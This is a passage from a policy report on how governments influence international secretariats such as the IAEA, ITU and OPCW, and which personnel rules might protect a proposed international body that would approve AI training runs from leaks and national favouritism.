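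This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. An agency that already works closely with China has more reason to mention the Belt and Road, and may also appeal more to candidates China supports. Still, a head can change a report's wording without a vote, so an effect on wording is more plausible than one on the distribution of projects.

### Stone's argument: control as the price of staying

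Randall Stone, an American political scientist, explains in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) why other states put up with informal influence by the strongest. Instead of working through an international body, the strongest state can usually act alone, make separate deals or set up a rival body. The original body would be worth much less to the other members without that state.

According to Stone, the members of an international body make a bargain. Weaker states get a larger formal say than their power would justify, because they would have little reason to join if the strongest state had enough votes to win every dispute. In return, they let the strongest state bend the normal procedures when its vital interests are at stake. The bargain lasts only if the strongest state does this rarely.

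Stone's main evidence is from the IMF. His earlier work on its lending in Africa found that it was less strict about broken loan conditions when the borrower had close ties to leading donor countries. Liu (2026) found a related pattern across international organisations, which expanded into climate change and AI only when their most powerful backer made the issue a priority, and cut back when that backer lost interest. The influence did not depend on the officials' nationality in either case, so a powerful state may not need its own nationals in the secretariat.

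UN appointments partly fit the theory. Global Observatory says that some posts customarily go to certain countries to keep important donors engaged. People also think less of a UN body when its head is American or Chinese, which suggests why a great power might prefer quiet influence to an obvious takeover.

But it is not clear that weaker states have agreed to the bargain. The General Assembly has repeatedly passed resolutions against national monopolies on senior posts. Other governments also could not have tolerated the United States hiding listening equipment in UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq, because they did not know about it. Nor does the threat to leave explain why Finland and Norway did so well in getting posts, since the UN could manage without them. The Finland and Norway result is a smaller problem for Stone, whose theory is mainly about overriding decisions rather than sharing out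 jobs.

The theory is also hard to disprove. The United States left the WHO and is leaving UNESCO, despite decades of influence in both. Stone's supporters could reply that it left because it no longer had enough control. Unless researchers measure how much control the United States had before it decided to leave, the theory could explain any outcome.

Lam and Fung argue that a powerful state cannot credibly threaten to leave a body that has no good substitute, so it tries harder to control the body from inside. Their example is the World Intellectual Property Organization, whose head has authority over thousands of confidential patent applications. The same reasoning applies to the ITU's register of frequencies and fits the American campaign of 2022. If Stone is right, other members of these bodies should be less willing to tolerate special treatment for the strongest state, because they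 have less reason to fear that it will leave.

### How far this applies to technical judgements

The findings about money are weak evidence about whether officials would falsify a measurement. Another laboratory can test a uranium sample and expose an inspector's false report, whereas a commissioner who gives his own country a little more money has made no technical mistake that a colleague could expose.

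These findings are more relevant where a technical agency has to share out something scarce. ITU officials decide how to assign too few engineers to a long queue of satellite filings, and IAEA officials decide where to send inspectors. These choices are closer to dividing a budget, because several answers may be defensible and outsiders can't easily tell which one a neutral official would have chosen.

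Professional training does not remove national bias when the decision is a matter of judgement. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that judges voted for their own country in about 90 per cent of the cases in which it was a party. In other cases, they tended to favour countries that resembled their own in wealth, culture or political system. Some may sincerely have found arguments from a familiar legal tradition more convincing. Members of the ITU's Radio Regulations Board must stay out of their own country's cases, but that rule would not stop them from favouring similar countries.

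Researchers could run a good test for home-country favouritism at the ITU because filings there are dated. They could measure how a country's waiting times changed after one of its nationals took over the radio bureau, and compare this with the change in other countries' waiting times over the same years, allowing for the size and complexity of each filing. They would have to repeat the comparison for several changes of director, since one would not be enough for a firm conclusion. At the IAEA, outsiders could not check whether inspectors treated similar sites in different countries alike, because much of the information they would need is confidential.

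## Which of these pressures would reach a body that approves AI compute use?

A body that approved AI computing jobs would choose which requests to take up first and whom to assign to them, and outsiders find favouritism hardest to detect in choices of this kind. Researchers have drafted several designs for such a body, and the design affects which pressures would reach it. For example, a campaign for votes would achieve nothing if the body made no decisions by vote.

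### A draft treaty with two gatekeepers

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Members would have to keep every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) at declared and monitored sites.

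Developers would need approval for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Smaller runs would need no approval, and larger ones would be banned, apart from special exceptions. The upper limit is about a third of the operations the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the body would mostly rule on medium-sized runs.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make policy by consensus. It would appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once, to run a Coalition Technical Body with seven divisions. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Before a run could start, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Unlike IAEA inspectors, they would represent their governments.

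The articles leave the rest of the staff almost undefined. They have no rules on recruitment or nationality, and unlike the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute, they don't ban officials from taking instructions from governments. One division would include a representative of each member state. A state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors and five days to answer another state's complaint, but the articles set no deadline for approving a training run. They also don't provide for an acting head if the two governments can't agree on one. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, so some of these gaps may be deliberate.

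Both governments would have to agree to recall a Director-General, so neither could repeat the American campaign against José Bustani at the OPCW without the other's help. But either could block a second term, which would give the Director-General a reason to avoid offending either. The Council's two members would also pay the whole regular budget, so late payment by one would do far more damage than it does at the IAEA.

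### Other designs

Most other proposals focus on technology or on the general form of an institution. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compute cluster that several states would acquire together, and compares it to a central plant that enriches uranium for many power stations. The cluster's staff would run the chips themselves, so they would have closer access to the work than reviewers have. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also takes the IAEA as a model, because it combines inspections with technical assistance.

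Another idea is to build the permission into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out a very large training run only with a digital licence, which all or most of a group of governments might have to sign. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several international proposals and finds that they all depend on mechanisms, such as meters inside the chips, that are not yet good enough to enforce a treaty.

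Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace verification technology that is still immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking building designs, to make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. A body that started work before the technology matured would therefore need more inspectors, and governments would have more posts to compete for.

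### Where official talks stand

Governments are far from creating a body that approves AI compute use. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the AI dialogue. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

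Scher and colleagues sketch six stages towards their treaty. Secure communication between American and Chinese AI officials comes in the second stage, and the approval body would not start work until the fourth.

The wider diplomatic agreements on AI have broad support but are weak. More than 80 states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue. The panel assesses evidence for governments and cannot approve or forbid anything.

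### Posts in the new AI bodies

The UN panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino-American journalist. They presented its preliminary findings in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel needs scientific independence and political legitimacy. A panel would have little influence if its members were scientists whom governments distrust or diplomats whom scientists ignore.

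One public dispute about the panel concerned money. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Checking members' nationalities would not have revealed these links. A body that approves compute use would face a worse version of this problem, because its decisions could be worth a great deal to a particular company.

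China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives its aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but does not name a head.

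China will probably supply many of the organisation's staff, whoever leads it, because Chinese applicants can work in Shanghai without moving abroad, much as Austrians can at the IAEA in Vienna. A founder can also shape an organisation's habits before rivals join. But the organisation could not approve the use of chips in the United States without American consent, so winning its top post would not give China much power over American developers.

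### One application, step by step

Suppose a French company wants to train a model to read medical scans, using 5 × 10²³ operations. This would take about a week on 800 H100 chips. The company applies for approval to a body with MIRI's thresholds and a permanent staff like the IAEA's. This hypothetical case illustrates where each pressure could act.

At intake, officials check that the application is complete. Under MIRI's draft, it would include all the training code and data, and officials could ask for any further document they wanted. An official who wanted to delay a company could keep requesting more. A government could influence this step by getting its people into junior posts, or by keeping the body's budget too small to hire enough staff. A backlog can also form without anyone intending it, as with the ITU's satellite filings, but officials would still manage the queue.

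The officials then classify the job. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, with a presumption of approval, if the Director-General considers the work safe. The company would lose this advantage if officials decided that its model was a general-purpose system that could also read scans. They would also check its methods against the Technical Body's list of approved techniques. Choosing the head would give a government the most influence at this step, because one interpretation could affect every later application of the same kind, much as the Radio Regulations Board's general rules affect later satellite filings. The power to interpret rules can also hurt a competitor, as an interpretation of a boiler standard did in the Hydrolevel case.

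A government would most want its own people involved in the next stage, technical review. It could encourage its nationals to apply for posts or pay for experts the body could not afford, which is how American intelligence officers joined the UN's inspections in Iraq. MIRI's draft offers some protection, since the body would log who had opened sensitive data and inspectors could not take storage devices away.

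But the Technical Body would also have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received or generated, unfiltered. Neither would need a spy on the staff to learn a great deal about the French company's work, and France would have no matching right to learn about American or Chinese work. The company might even worry about its finished model, because the Technical Body could ask for copies during and after training. Another article would stop governments from getting models that they had not trained, but the draft does not settle whether that article or the duty to share all information would prevail.

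After the review, officials write a recommendation. If the people who decide have no time to read the code, they will rely on the recommendation's wording. An official could truthfully describe the same small risk from the French model as "low" or as "impossible to exclude". The head's outlook affects that choice of wording, as it seems to have done in Yukiya Amano's blunter reports on Iran.

Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese inspectors make the decision, and either could refuse or demand changes. The two governments would have little reason to lobby the staff at this point because each would already have a veto. If a board of member states voted instead, the great powers would have to campaign for votes as they do in Vienna, and small differences in how the board counted abstentions could matter.

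Once training begins, inspectors monitor the chips to check that they are doing the declared job. Officials choose how closely to watch each site, and MIRI's draft would allow lighter inspection where a facility was sensitive for national security. A state with nationals in this division might get lighter inspection for more of its data centres. The state under inspection could also influence who inspects it. Iran barred experienced IAEA inspectors, and the draft would let a state reject inspectors whom the body proposed to send to a suspected secret site.

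### What a share of the reviewers is worth

MIRI's draft has no review panels, but another body might let panels of three reviewers decide by majority vote. The following illustrative calculation assumes that a computer picks the reviewers at random from a pool and that one state supplies 8.6 per cent of the pool, the American share of the IAEA's regular professional staff in June 2025.

The chance that a panel includes at least one of that state's nationals is

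1 − (1 − 0.086)³ = 0.236, or about 24 per cent.

To control the outcome, the state would need two or three of the seats. The chance of that is

3 × 0.086² × 0.914 + 0.086³ = 0.021, or about 2 per cent.

Now suppose that a rival country's developers submit ten applications. The chance that the state's nationals sit on at least one of the ten panels is

1 − (1 − 0.236)¹⁰ = 0.93, or about 93 per cent.

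A state with a modest share of the staff would therefore rarely control a decision, but it would almost certainly have a national in a position to see some of its rival's secrets. The chance of a leak would be lower than this 93 per cent chance of access, since most officials would presumably keep the secrets they learned.

A compute-approval body might also draw its staff from a much narrower range of countries than the IAEA does, because few countries have many people who can judge a large training run. The next table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

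| State's share of reviewers | At least one seat on a panel | Majority of a panel | At least one seat on ten panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 24% | 2% | 93% |
| 25% | 58% | 16% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% | almost 100% |

As a state's share of the reviewers rises, its chance of controlling a panel grows faster than its chance of having a seat on one. If its share went from 8.6 to 40 per cent, the state would be about three times as likely to have a seat on a given panel, but about 17 times as likely to have a majority.

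A state's influence would depend on the voting rule as much as on its number of reviewers. If panels had to be unanimous, one reviewer could block an application, so the state with 8.6 per cent of the reviewers could block 24 per cent of applications. Keeping an applicant's compatriots off the panel would also make a rival state more likely to get a seat. If the applicant's country supplied 20 per cent of the reviewers, excluding them would raise the rival's share of eligible reviewers from 8.6 to nearly 11 per cent, and its chance of a seat from 24 to 29 per cent.

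### The official who picks the panel

These odds hold only if nobody chooses the reviewers. An official who assigned them by hand could put a compatriot on every panel that handled a rival's application, which would raise the chance of access from 24 per cent to 100 per cent.

The official could also gain control without leaving much trace. A hundred applications with three reviewers each would create 300 seats, and a state with 8.6 per cent of the staff could expect about 26 of them. If seats were drawn at random, the state would have a majority on about two panels. By pairing its nationals, the official could give it a majority on 13 panels with the same 26 seats. An auditor who only compared each country's share of seats with its share of the staff would find nothing wrong.

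An official who knew the reviewers well could also send a rival's application to the strictest of them, none of whom need come from the favoured state. For a government that could place only one person in the secretariat, the post that assigns reviewers might therefore be worth more than a dozen reviewers' posts.

### How delay can favour one developer

The official who manages the queue could favor one company without influencing the panel. Suppose that an American and a Chinese company apply on the same day to train similar models, and that each run would take a week. Officials approve one after 30 days and the other after 120. The first company gets a three-month lead with customers, but the body's statistics show only two approvals and no refusals.

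Whether three months matters depends on how close the competition is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a body licensed the most advanced models, officials could erase that lead by taking six months longer to review American applications. The effect would be smaller under MIRI's draft, because nobody could legally train such models, but companies would still compete to sell the models they were allowed to train.

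A delay would not show that officials were cheating, because the American company might have used an unusual method or sent incomplete data. An investigator could compare waiting times, as researchers could at the ITU, but the body might receive too few similar applications for a reliable result.

### Where the comparison with older bodies breaks down

The ITU and the IAEA are imperfect guides because the stakes would be much higher for an approval body. It could stop a project on which a company had spent billions, or one that a government considered vital to its security. If most important applications affected a great power's vital interests, that power would interfere too often to sustain the bargain that Randall Stone describes.

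Chips and expertise are also far more concentrated than votes at the ITU. In a compute body, countries with many chips could ignore a majority that had almost none. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so many qualified reviewers would be former colleagues of the people whose applications they judged. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an international AI institution, and this evidence suggests that a company might do so more easily than a government.

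Case-by-case permission also creates more opportunities for favouritism than a general rule does. A company can often ignore an unwelcome technical standard, but not a refusal to let it use its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that rules that apply to everyone are hard to use against a particular developer. Licensing each training run separately removes this protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a body limited to verification would be harder to abuse, partly because chip users could refuse an improper request for proof. Such a body would also have less power to stop a dangerous project.

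The evidence is also harder to check. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the IAEA's inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. Compute is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and estimate the operations in a training run. But they would also have to judge how dangerous a model would be before it existed, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can do this with confidence. Because honest reviewers could easily disagree, it would be hard to show that a reviewer had been dishonest.

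Leaving might be easier for the states that matter most. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences. Under MIRI's stricter draft, a departing state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms might deter a small state, but they are a much less believable threat against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and many chips at home. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

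### The case that capture is the main danger

A governing body would review only a fraction of the work. The closest domestic comparison is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose nearly 3,000 employees oversee 54 nuclear power plants. Its commissioners leave most licensing to subordinate boards and make the final decision on disputes and appeals, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). An international body with thousands of applications would have to delegate at least as much, and a government with allies on the staff could benefit from many small decisions without using a veto.

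The same paper adds that worries about foreign competition could make officials accept more risk without intending to. An American reviewer who believed American AI was safer, or a Chinese reviewer who believed the opposite, could favor applicants from their own country without being told to.

Capturing this body would also be more valuable than capturing the ITU or the IAEA. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that the governments controlling a worldwide compute regime could use it for their own interests instead of international security. Weaker members might be unable to leave, because MIRI's draft treaty would deny AI chips to countries outside it. That would remove one of the usual limits on a secretariat that abused its position.

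### The case that deadlock or withdrawal is likelier

The opposing argument is that the United States and China would not let the staff become so powerful. Both would demand vetoes, and states often use them. The UN Security Council has deadlocked over choosing a new Secretary-General, which is a simpler question than whether a rival may train a powerful model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes a similar point about the IAEA, which depends on the Security Council for enforcement, even though a permanent member can use its position there to protect itself or an ally.

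Capture might also destroy the body, which cannot work unless both the United States and China are reasonably satisfied with it. If Chinese officials came to believe that the staff were helping American companies, China could refuse every American application or withdraw. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, although the treaty had no end date.

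Under MIRI's draft, no run could start without American and Chinese approval, so a deadlock would in effect ban the runs in dispute. Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous training and might accept that. But the country with fewer applications waiting would lose less from a deadlock and could ask for concessions in return for its approval. If both countries had many applications waiting, fear of retaliation would probably keep each from blocking most of the other's.

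In a body like the one in MIRI's draft, deadlock between the United States and China looks like a greater danger than either country capturing the staff. Each could already stop a training run, see the information and block the choice of a head, so it would gain little from capture. Capture would be much more likely in a body without vetoes, where officials or panels decided by majority, but neither country seems likely to join one.

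Under MIRI's draft treaty, other countries would be in a weaker position than the United States and China. Those two governments could approve each other's applications and leave a French company's waiting, to protect their own firms. They could do this without capturing the secretariat, because the treaty itself would give them the power. France could complain, but the complaint would go to the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

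## Which personnel rules make a secretariat harder to capture, and have they worked?

Personnel rules would matter most in a compute-approval body whose officials or panels could decide cases without an American or Chinese veto. Officials there could do harm by passing a developer's secrets to a government or by favouring one state's applications. A rule that helps with one problem often does nothing about the other. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, based partly on the record of existing bodies and partly on reasoning.

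| Rule | Example | Effect on leaks | Effect on biased decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on staff members' years of service | OPCW | Weak or harmful | Mixed |
| Term limit for the head | ITU | None | Modest |
| Several separately elected officials | ITU | None | Modest |
| High majority to appoint the head | IAEA | None | Modest |
| Cap on one state's share of the whole staff | UN Secretariat (targets only) | Weak | Weak |
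| Cap on one state's nationals on a panel | International Court of Justice | Weak | Strong |
| Recusal | Radio Regulations Board | None or harmful | Modest |
| Random assignment | World Trade Organization appeals | Modest | Strong |
| Ban on sponsored staff | UN inspections in Iraq after 1999 | Modest | Modest |
| Protection against dismissal | Most UN agencies | None | Mixed |
| Income no single member can stop | World Intellectual Property Organization | Indirect | Modest |

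### Limits on length of service

Officials who must leave after a few years can't control a procedure for decades, and each departure lets managers hire from an under-represented country. But these officials also have to think about their next employer, which may be their own government.

The IAEA usually gives professional staff a first contract of two or three years and extends it to a maximum of seven. People call this the seven-year rule, although no such formal rule exists, according to *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), a report from the Vienna think tank VCDNP. The agency at first exempted its inspectors because they were expensive to train and their long experience was valuable. It began applying the limit to them only around 2009.

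The agency seems to have adopted the limit mainly to avoid lawsuits. In the 1990s staff whose contracts had ended appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which found in several cases that repeated extensions had led them to expect another.

The seven-year limit still has many exceptions. The IAEA reported that only 83 of its 1,136 regular professional staff, or 7 per cent, held a final contract in June 2025. If everyone stayed for exactly seven years and the last contract ran for two, about 29 per cent would hold one. Early departures could explain part of the gap, but the agency also expected 277 people to leave at retirement age over the next seven years.

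VCDNP warns that strict rotation could drive away good technical candidates and make inspectors less independent of national interests. But without rotation, weak performers can stay until retirement and block other people's promotion. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, wanted the agency to reconsider its rotation policy and its pay because private companies were competing for the same specialists (Goldschmidt 2010).

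The OPCW has applied its seven-year limit more strictly, and the costs are easier to see there. In 2023 it lost 35 inspectors to the limit, 21 of them team leaders, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Its members have gradually loosened the rule:

- Since 2014 they have let the Director-General rehire former inspectors. The current rule allows this for up to three years, and for no more than a fifth of inspector posts.
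- In November 2023 they allowed up to three one-year extensions for as many as ten staff at a time (OPCW (2023)).
- In March 2025 the Executive Council let up to 20 former staff at a time return for another seven years, normally after three years away (OPCW (2025)).

The last change took longer because members had to weigh keeping expertise against distributing posts geographically. The ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama led talks on the tenure limit in 2023. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) records that most delegations supported modest changes, but some opposed general rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Those regions gain posts when staff leave. Members have defended the limit as a way to prevent lifelong careers at the OPCW, but in these decisions they cited no case in which it had stopped a government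 from influencing staff.

A compute-approval body would lose less expertise through rotation, because knowledge of AI training methods goes out of date quickly. The greater danger would be leaks. If the body had 350 reviewers and a seven-year limit, about 50 would leave each year, and many would join AI companies whose rivals' plans they had read. The body could pay them to stay out of the industry for a year after they left, but that would be expensive and would not stop them from talking to a government.

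### Term limits for the head

The ITU limits its elected officials to two four-year terms in any one post, but they may then run for a different post. Houlin Zhao served two terms as standardization director, two as Deputy Secretary-General and two as Secretary-General, a total of 24 years in elected office.

The IAEA does not limit how many terms its head can serve, although nearly every other international organisation has adopted the two-term limit that UN inspectors recommend, according to InDepthNews (2019). Members discussed a limit in 2009, and Russia opposed it. Russia's representative said privately that the decision was "political" because officials in Moscow saw term limits as a criticism of earlier heads, according to an American cable on WikiLeaks (2009).

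A two-term limit frees heads from seeking re-election only in their second term, so during the first they still need the votes of the governments they deal with. A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure, but heads could still hope for a better job elsewhere. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports this concern about Rafael Grossi's campaign.

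The head of a compute-approval body could serve one long term and then wait two years before joining an AI company or seeking another international post. Some good candidates would turn down the job under these rules, and a poor choice would stay in office longer.

### Several elected officials

The ITU's Constitution requires its five elected officials to come from five different countries, so no country can hold both the top post and the leadership of the standards bureau. This probably limited how much Zhao could help Chinese proposals, because the members had elected the standards director separately.

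Elections also give directors a reason to please the governments whose requests they handle. Doreen Bogdan-Martin and Chaesub Lee both ran for higher posts while directing bureaux. A director who needs about 90 votes has little reason to serve just one great power, but may find it hard to refuse a request from a large group of states.

A compute-approval body could have one elected official oversee applications and another, from a different country, oversee inspections. But if the United States and China each took one post, they could use the posts to obstruct each other.

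### Caps on nationality

The UN Secretariat calculates a "desirable range" of posts for each member state, based mainly on its budget contribution and an equal share for every member. These ranges are targets, and managers can still hire someone from a country above its range.

Even a strict cap on a state's share of the whole staff would do little to prevent leaks or biased decisions. A state with under a tenth of the reviewers would still almost certainly see some of its rival's applications. Capping each state's share of a panel is more useful, and the International Court of Justice does this by allowing no two judges of the same nationality. If a state supplied 40 per cent of a compute body's reviewers, limiting it to one reviewer on each panel of three would cut its chance of a majority on a panel from 35 per cent to zero. Its chance of having at least one reviewer on the panel, and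 so of seeing the application, would remain about 78 per cent.

Caps can also keep out people the body needs. UNMOVIC, the commission that inspected Iraq after UNSCOM closed, had trouble finding people who had produced biological or chemical weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that they were few and came from very few states. The commission put them on teams with inspectors from other countries and gave everyone several weeks of training. It found that the other inspectors brought different views, which could temper the specialists' judgements, and that Iraq could not accuse every team of pursuing a hidden agenda.

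States can use a cap to remove competent people for political reasons. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control experts out of UNMOVIC.

A compute-approval body would face a similar shortage. If it capped Americans and Chinese at 20 per cent each, it would have to find at least 60 per cent of its reviewers elsewhere. Nationality would also be a poor guide to loyalty, because an Indian or French reviewer might have spent ten years at an American AI company. The body could also cap former employees of any one company, but this would shrink the pool further.

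### High majorities and empty posts

The IAEA's two-thirds rule is meant to produce a head whom most factions can accept. The Americans' preferred candidate, Yukiya Amano, still got the job, but the rule forced his supporters to win over governments outside their own camp.

Stricter rules increase the risk that nobody is appointed. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe choose their senior officials by consensus. In July 2020 Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey objected to reappointing two of them, and the wider agreement on appointments collapsed. The organisation lost its Secretary General and the heads of three other offices at once, and did not replace them until December. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also appoints by consensus. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to its Appellate Body that too few members remained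 to hear new appeals.

A two-thirds rule is less risky than consensus. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a disagreement between the United States and China could leave the top post empty. If a deputy took over automatically, a government that liked the deputy would gain by blocking every other candidate. Members could reduce that incentive by choosing the acting head by lot from several senior officials of different nationalities.

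### Recusal and random assignment

Recusal means officials stay out of cases in which they have an interest, as members of the Radio Regulations Board do. The WTO keeps citizens of the countries in a dispute off the first panel that hears it, unless both sides agree otherwise.

This stops the most obvious favouritism but not favours to allies. In a body that approves compute use, it would also slightly raise the chance that a rival sees the file.

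Random assignment removes an official's power to hand-pick panels. When the WTO's Appellate Body was working, three of its seven members heard each appeal, and it chose them by a rotation meant to be unpredictable to governments. The rotation's effect on bias is hard to measure because there were no hand-picked panels for comparison.

Choosing reviewers by lottery requires a large pool of competent people. If only six reviewers understood a new training method, a government could try to influence all six before the draw. Recusal shrinks the pool further. Suppose 30 people could judge an application, but ten had worked for the applicant and ten for its main competitor. If all 20 stood aside, the remaining ten would have to take every case like this, and companies would soon know who they were. The body might do better to let some former employees serve after a few years away from the company.

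### Bans on sponsored staff

In March 1997 the UN had 442 staff on loan, mostly paid by governments, the EU said in a UN debate (United Nations (1997)). Tanzania, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said that the system virtually excluded developing countries and threatened the UN's international character. Cuba accused some governments of using loaned staff to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information. In 1996 James Jonah of Sierra Leone, a former senior UN official, said that if he ran an intelligence service, the loan system would be the cheapest way to recruit officers (United Nations (1996)).

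The countries that paid most of the budget were divided. The EU said the prosecutors of war crimes in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia could not have achieved their results without loaned staff. The United States feared that replacing loaned staff with budgeted posts would break the spending ceiling. Japan wanted UN staff to do the work that members had assigned to the organisation, according to a United Nations record.

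That September the General Assembly restricted the loans to cases where the UN lacked the necessary expertise, or where a new or larger mission needed urgent help before members had approved the money. The budget committee had recommended these terms (United Nations, 1997).

Managers were slow to comply. In May 1998 Uganda complained of a growing tendency to undermine the restriction (United Nations (1998)). Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* gives a conservative estimate of about 300 loaned staff remaining, and one delegate said that the Secretariat kept giving different totals. The peacekeeping department planned to turn 106 posts into ordinary UN jobs open to all countries. The United States warned that moving too fast would weaken the department (United Nations (1998)), but in March 1999 one delegation said that the department's efficiency had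 not noticeably suffered (United Nations (1999)).

The inspections in Iraq are a better test. After the disclosures about UNSCOM, UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff on UN contracts, partly to keep intelligence agents out of its teams, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, but it had time to train the newcomers because Iraq refused to admit inspectors for about three years.

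In 111 days in Iraq, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no hidden stocks of chemical or biological weapons, despite American and British claims that they existed, and a much longer American-led search after the invasion did not overturn its findings. The new contracts probably helped, but UNMOVIC also had better training, its own equipment and Hans Blix's one-way rule on intelligence, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

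UNMOVIC still borrowed a few medical and communications specialists, and borrowing the latter was risky after what had happened at UNSCOM. A compute-approval body should apply the ban on lent staff first to its computer networks and monitoring devices, then to its reviewers. It could let governments pay for training courses, because staff lent for those would not see applications.

Such a ban would be expensive, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. In 1997, the president of a committee of UN staff unions complained that UN pay was uncompetitive (United Nations (1997)), and leading AI companies now pay experienced researchers several times a UN salary.

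### Protection against dismissal

International officials can usually challenge a dismissal before a tribunal. In the early 1950s the UN dismissed American staff who had refused to answer questions from a US Senate subcommittee about communism. The UN's tribunal awarded compensation to 11 of them, and in 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay. Those 11 did not get their jobs back, and neither did José Bustani when he won compensation half a century later.

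Fixed-term contracts weaken this protection, because a manager who wants to please a government can let a contract expire. UNMOVIC regarded the same power as a safeguard, since its chairman could decline to renew inspectors who did not meet its standards. But strong protection also helps biased officials. A manager might notice that one reviewer always asks Chinese companies for more documents, but struggle to prove misconduct before a tribunal.

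Staff associations want secure employment as well as independence. In July 2026 a federation of UN staff unions called for protecting colleagues' livelihoods and for a civil service independent of any state (UNISERV's *Opening of the session* (2026)). Its members would benefit from longer contracts, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A compute-approval body could give each reviewer one non-renewable six-year contract. No manager could then use an extension as a reward, and the body would still get new people regularly. An independent panel could dismiss a reviewer for offences that are easy to define, such as opening files without permission or hiding contacts with a government. The body would have to keep a slow or mediocre reviewer for the full six years, and it would still need to watch for reviewers who hoped to work for an applicant.

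### Income that no single member can stop

In its first years UNSCOM relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money. From 1996 it received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from the oil that the UN allowed Iraq to sell. UNMOVIC inherited this income and used it to hire its own staff and buy most of its own equipment. It therefore needed fewer technicians and devices from national governments, which also helped it protect secrets.

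The income was not completely secure, because the Security Council had to renew the oil programme every six months and any permanent member could have vetoed the renewal. But a veto would also have stopped the food and medicine the programme paid for, which made it a drastic way to punish the inspectors.

The World Intellectual Property Organization has more lasting protection against a government withholding its contribution, because over nine-tenths of its income comes from fees for services such as international patent applications.

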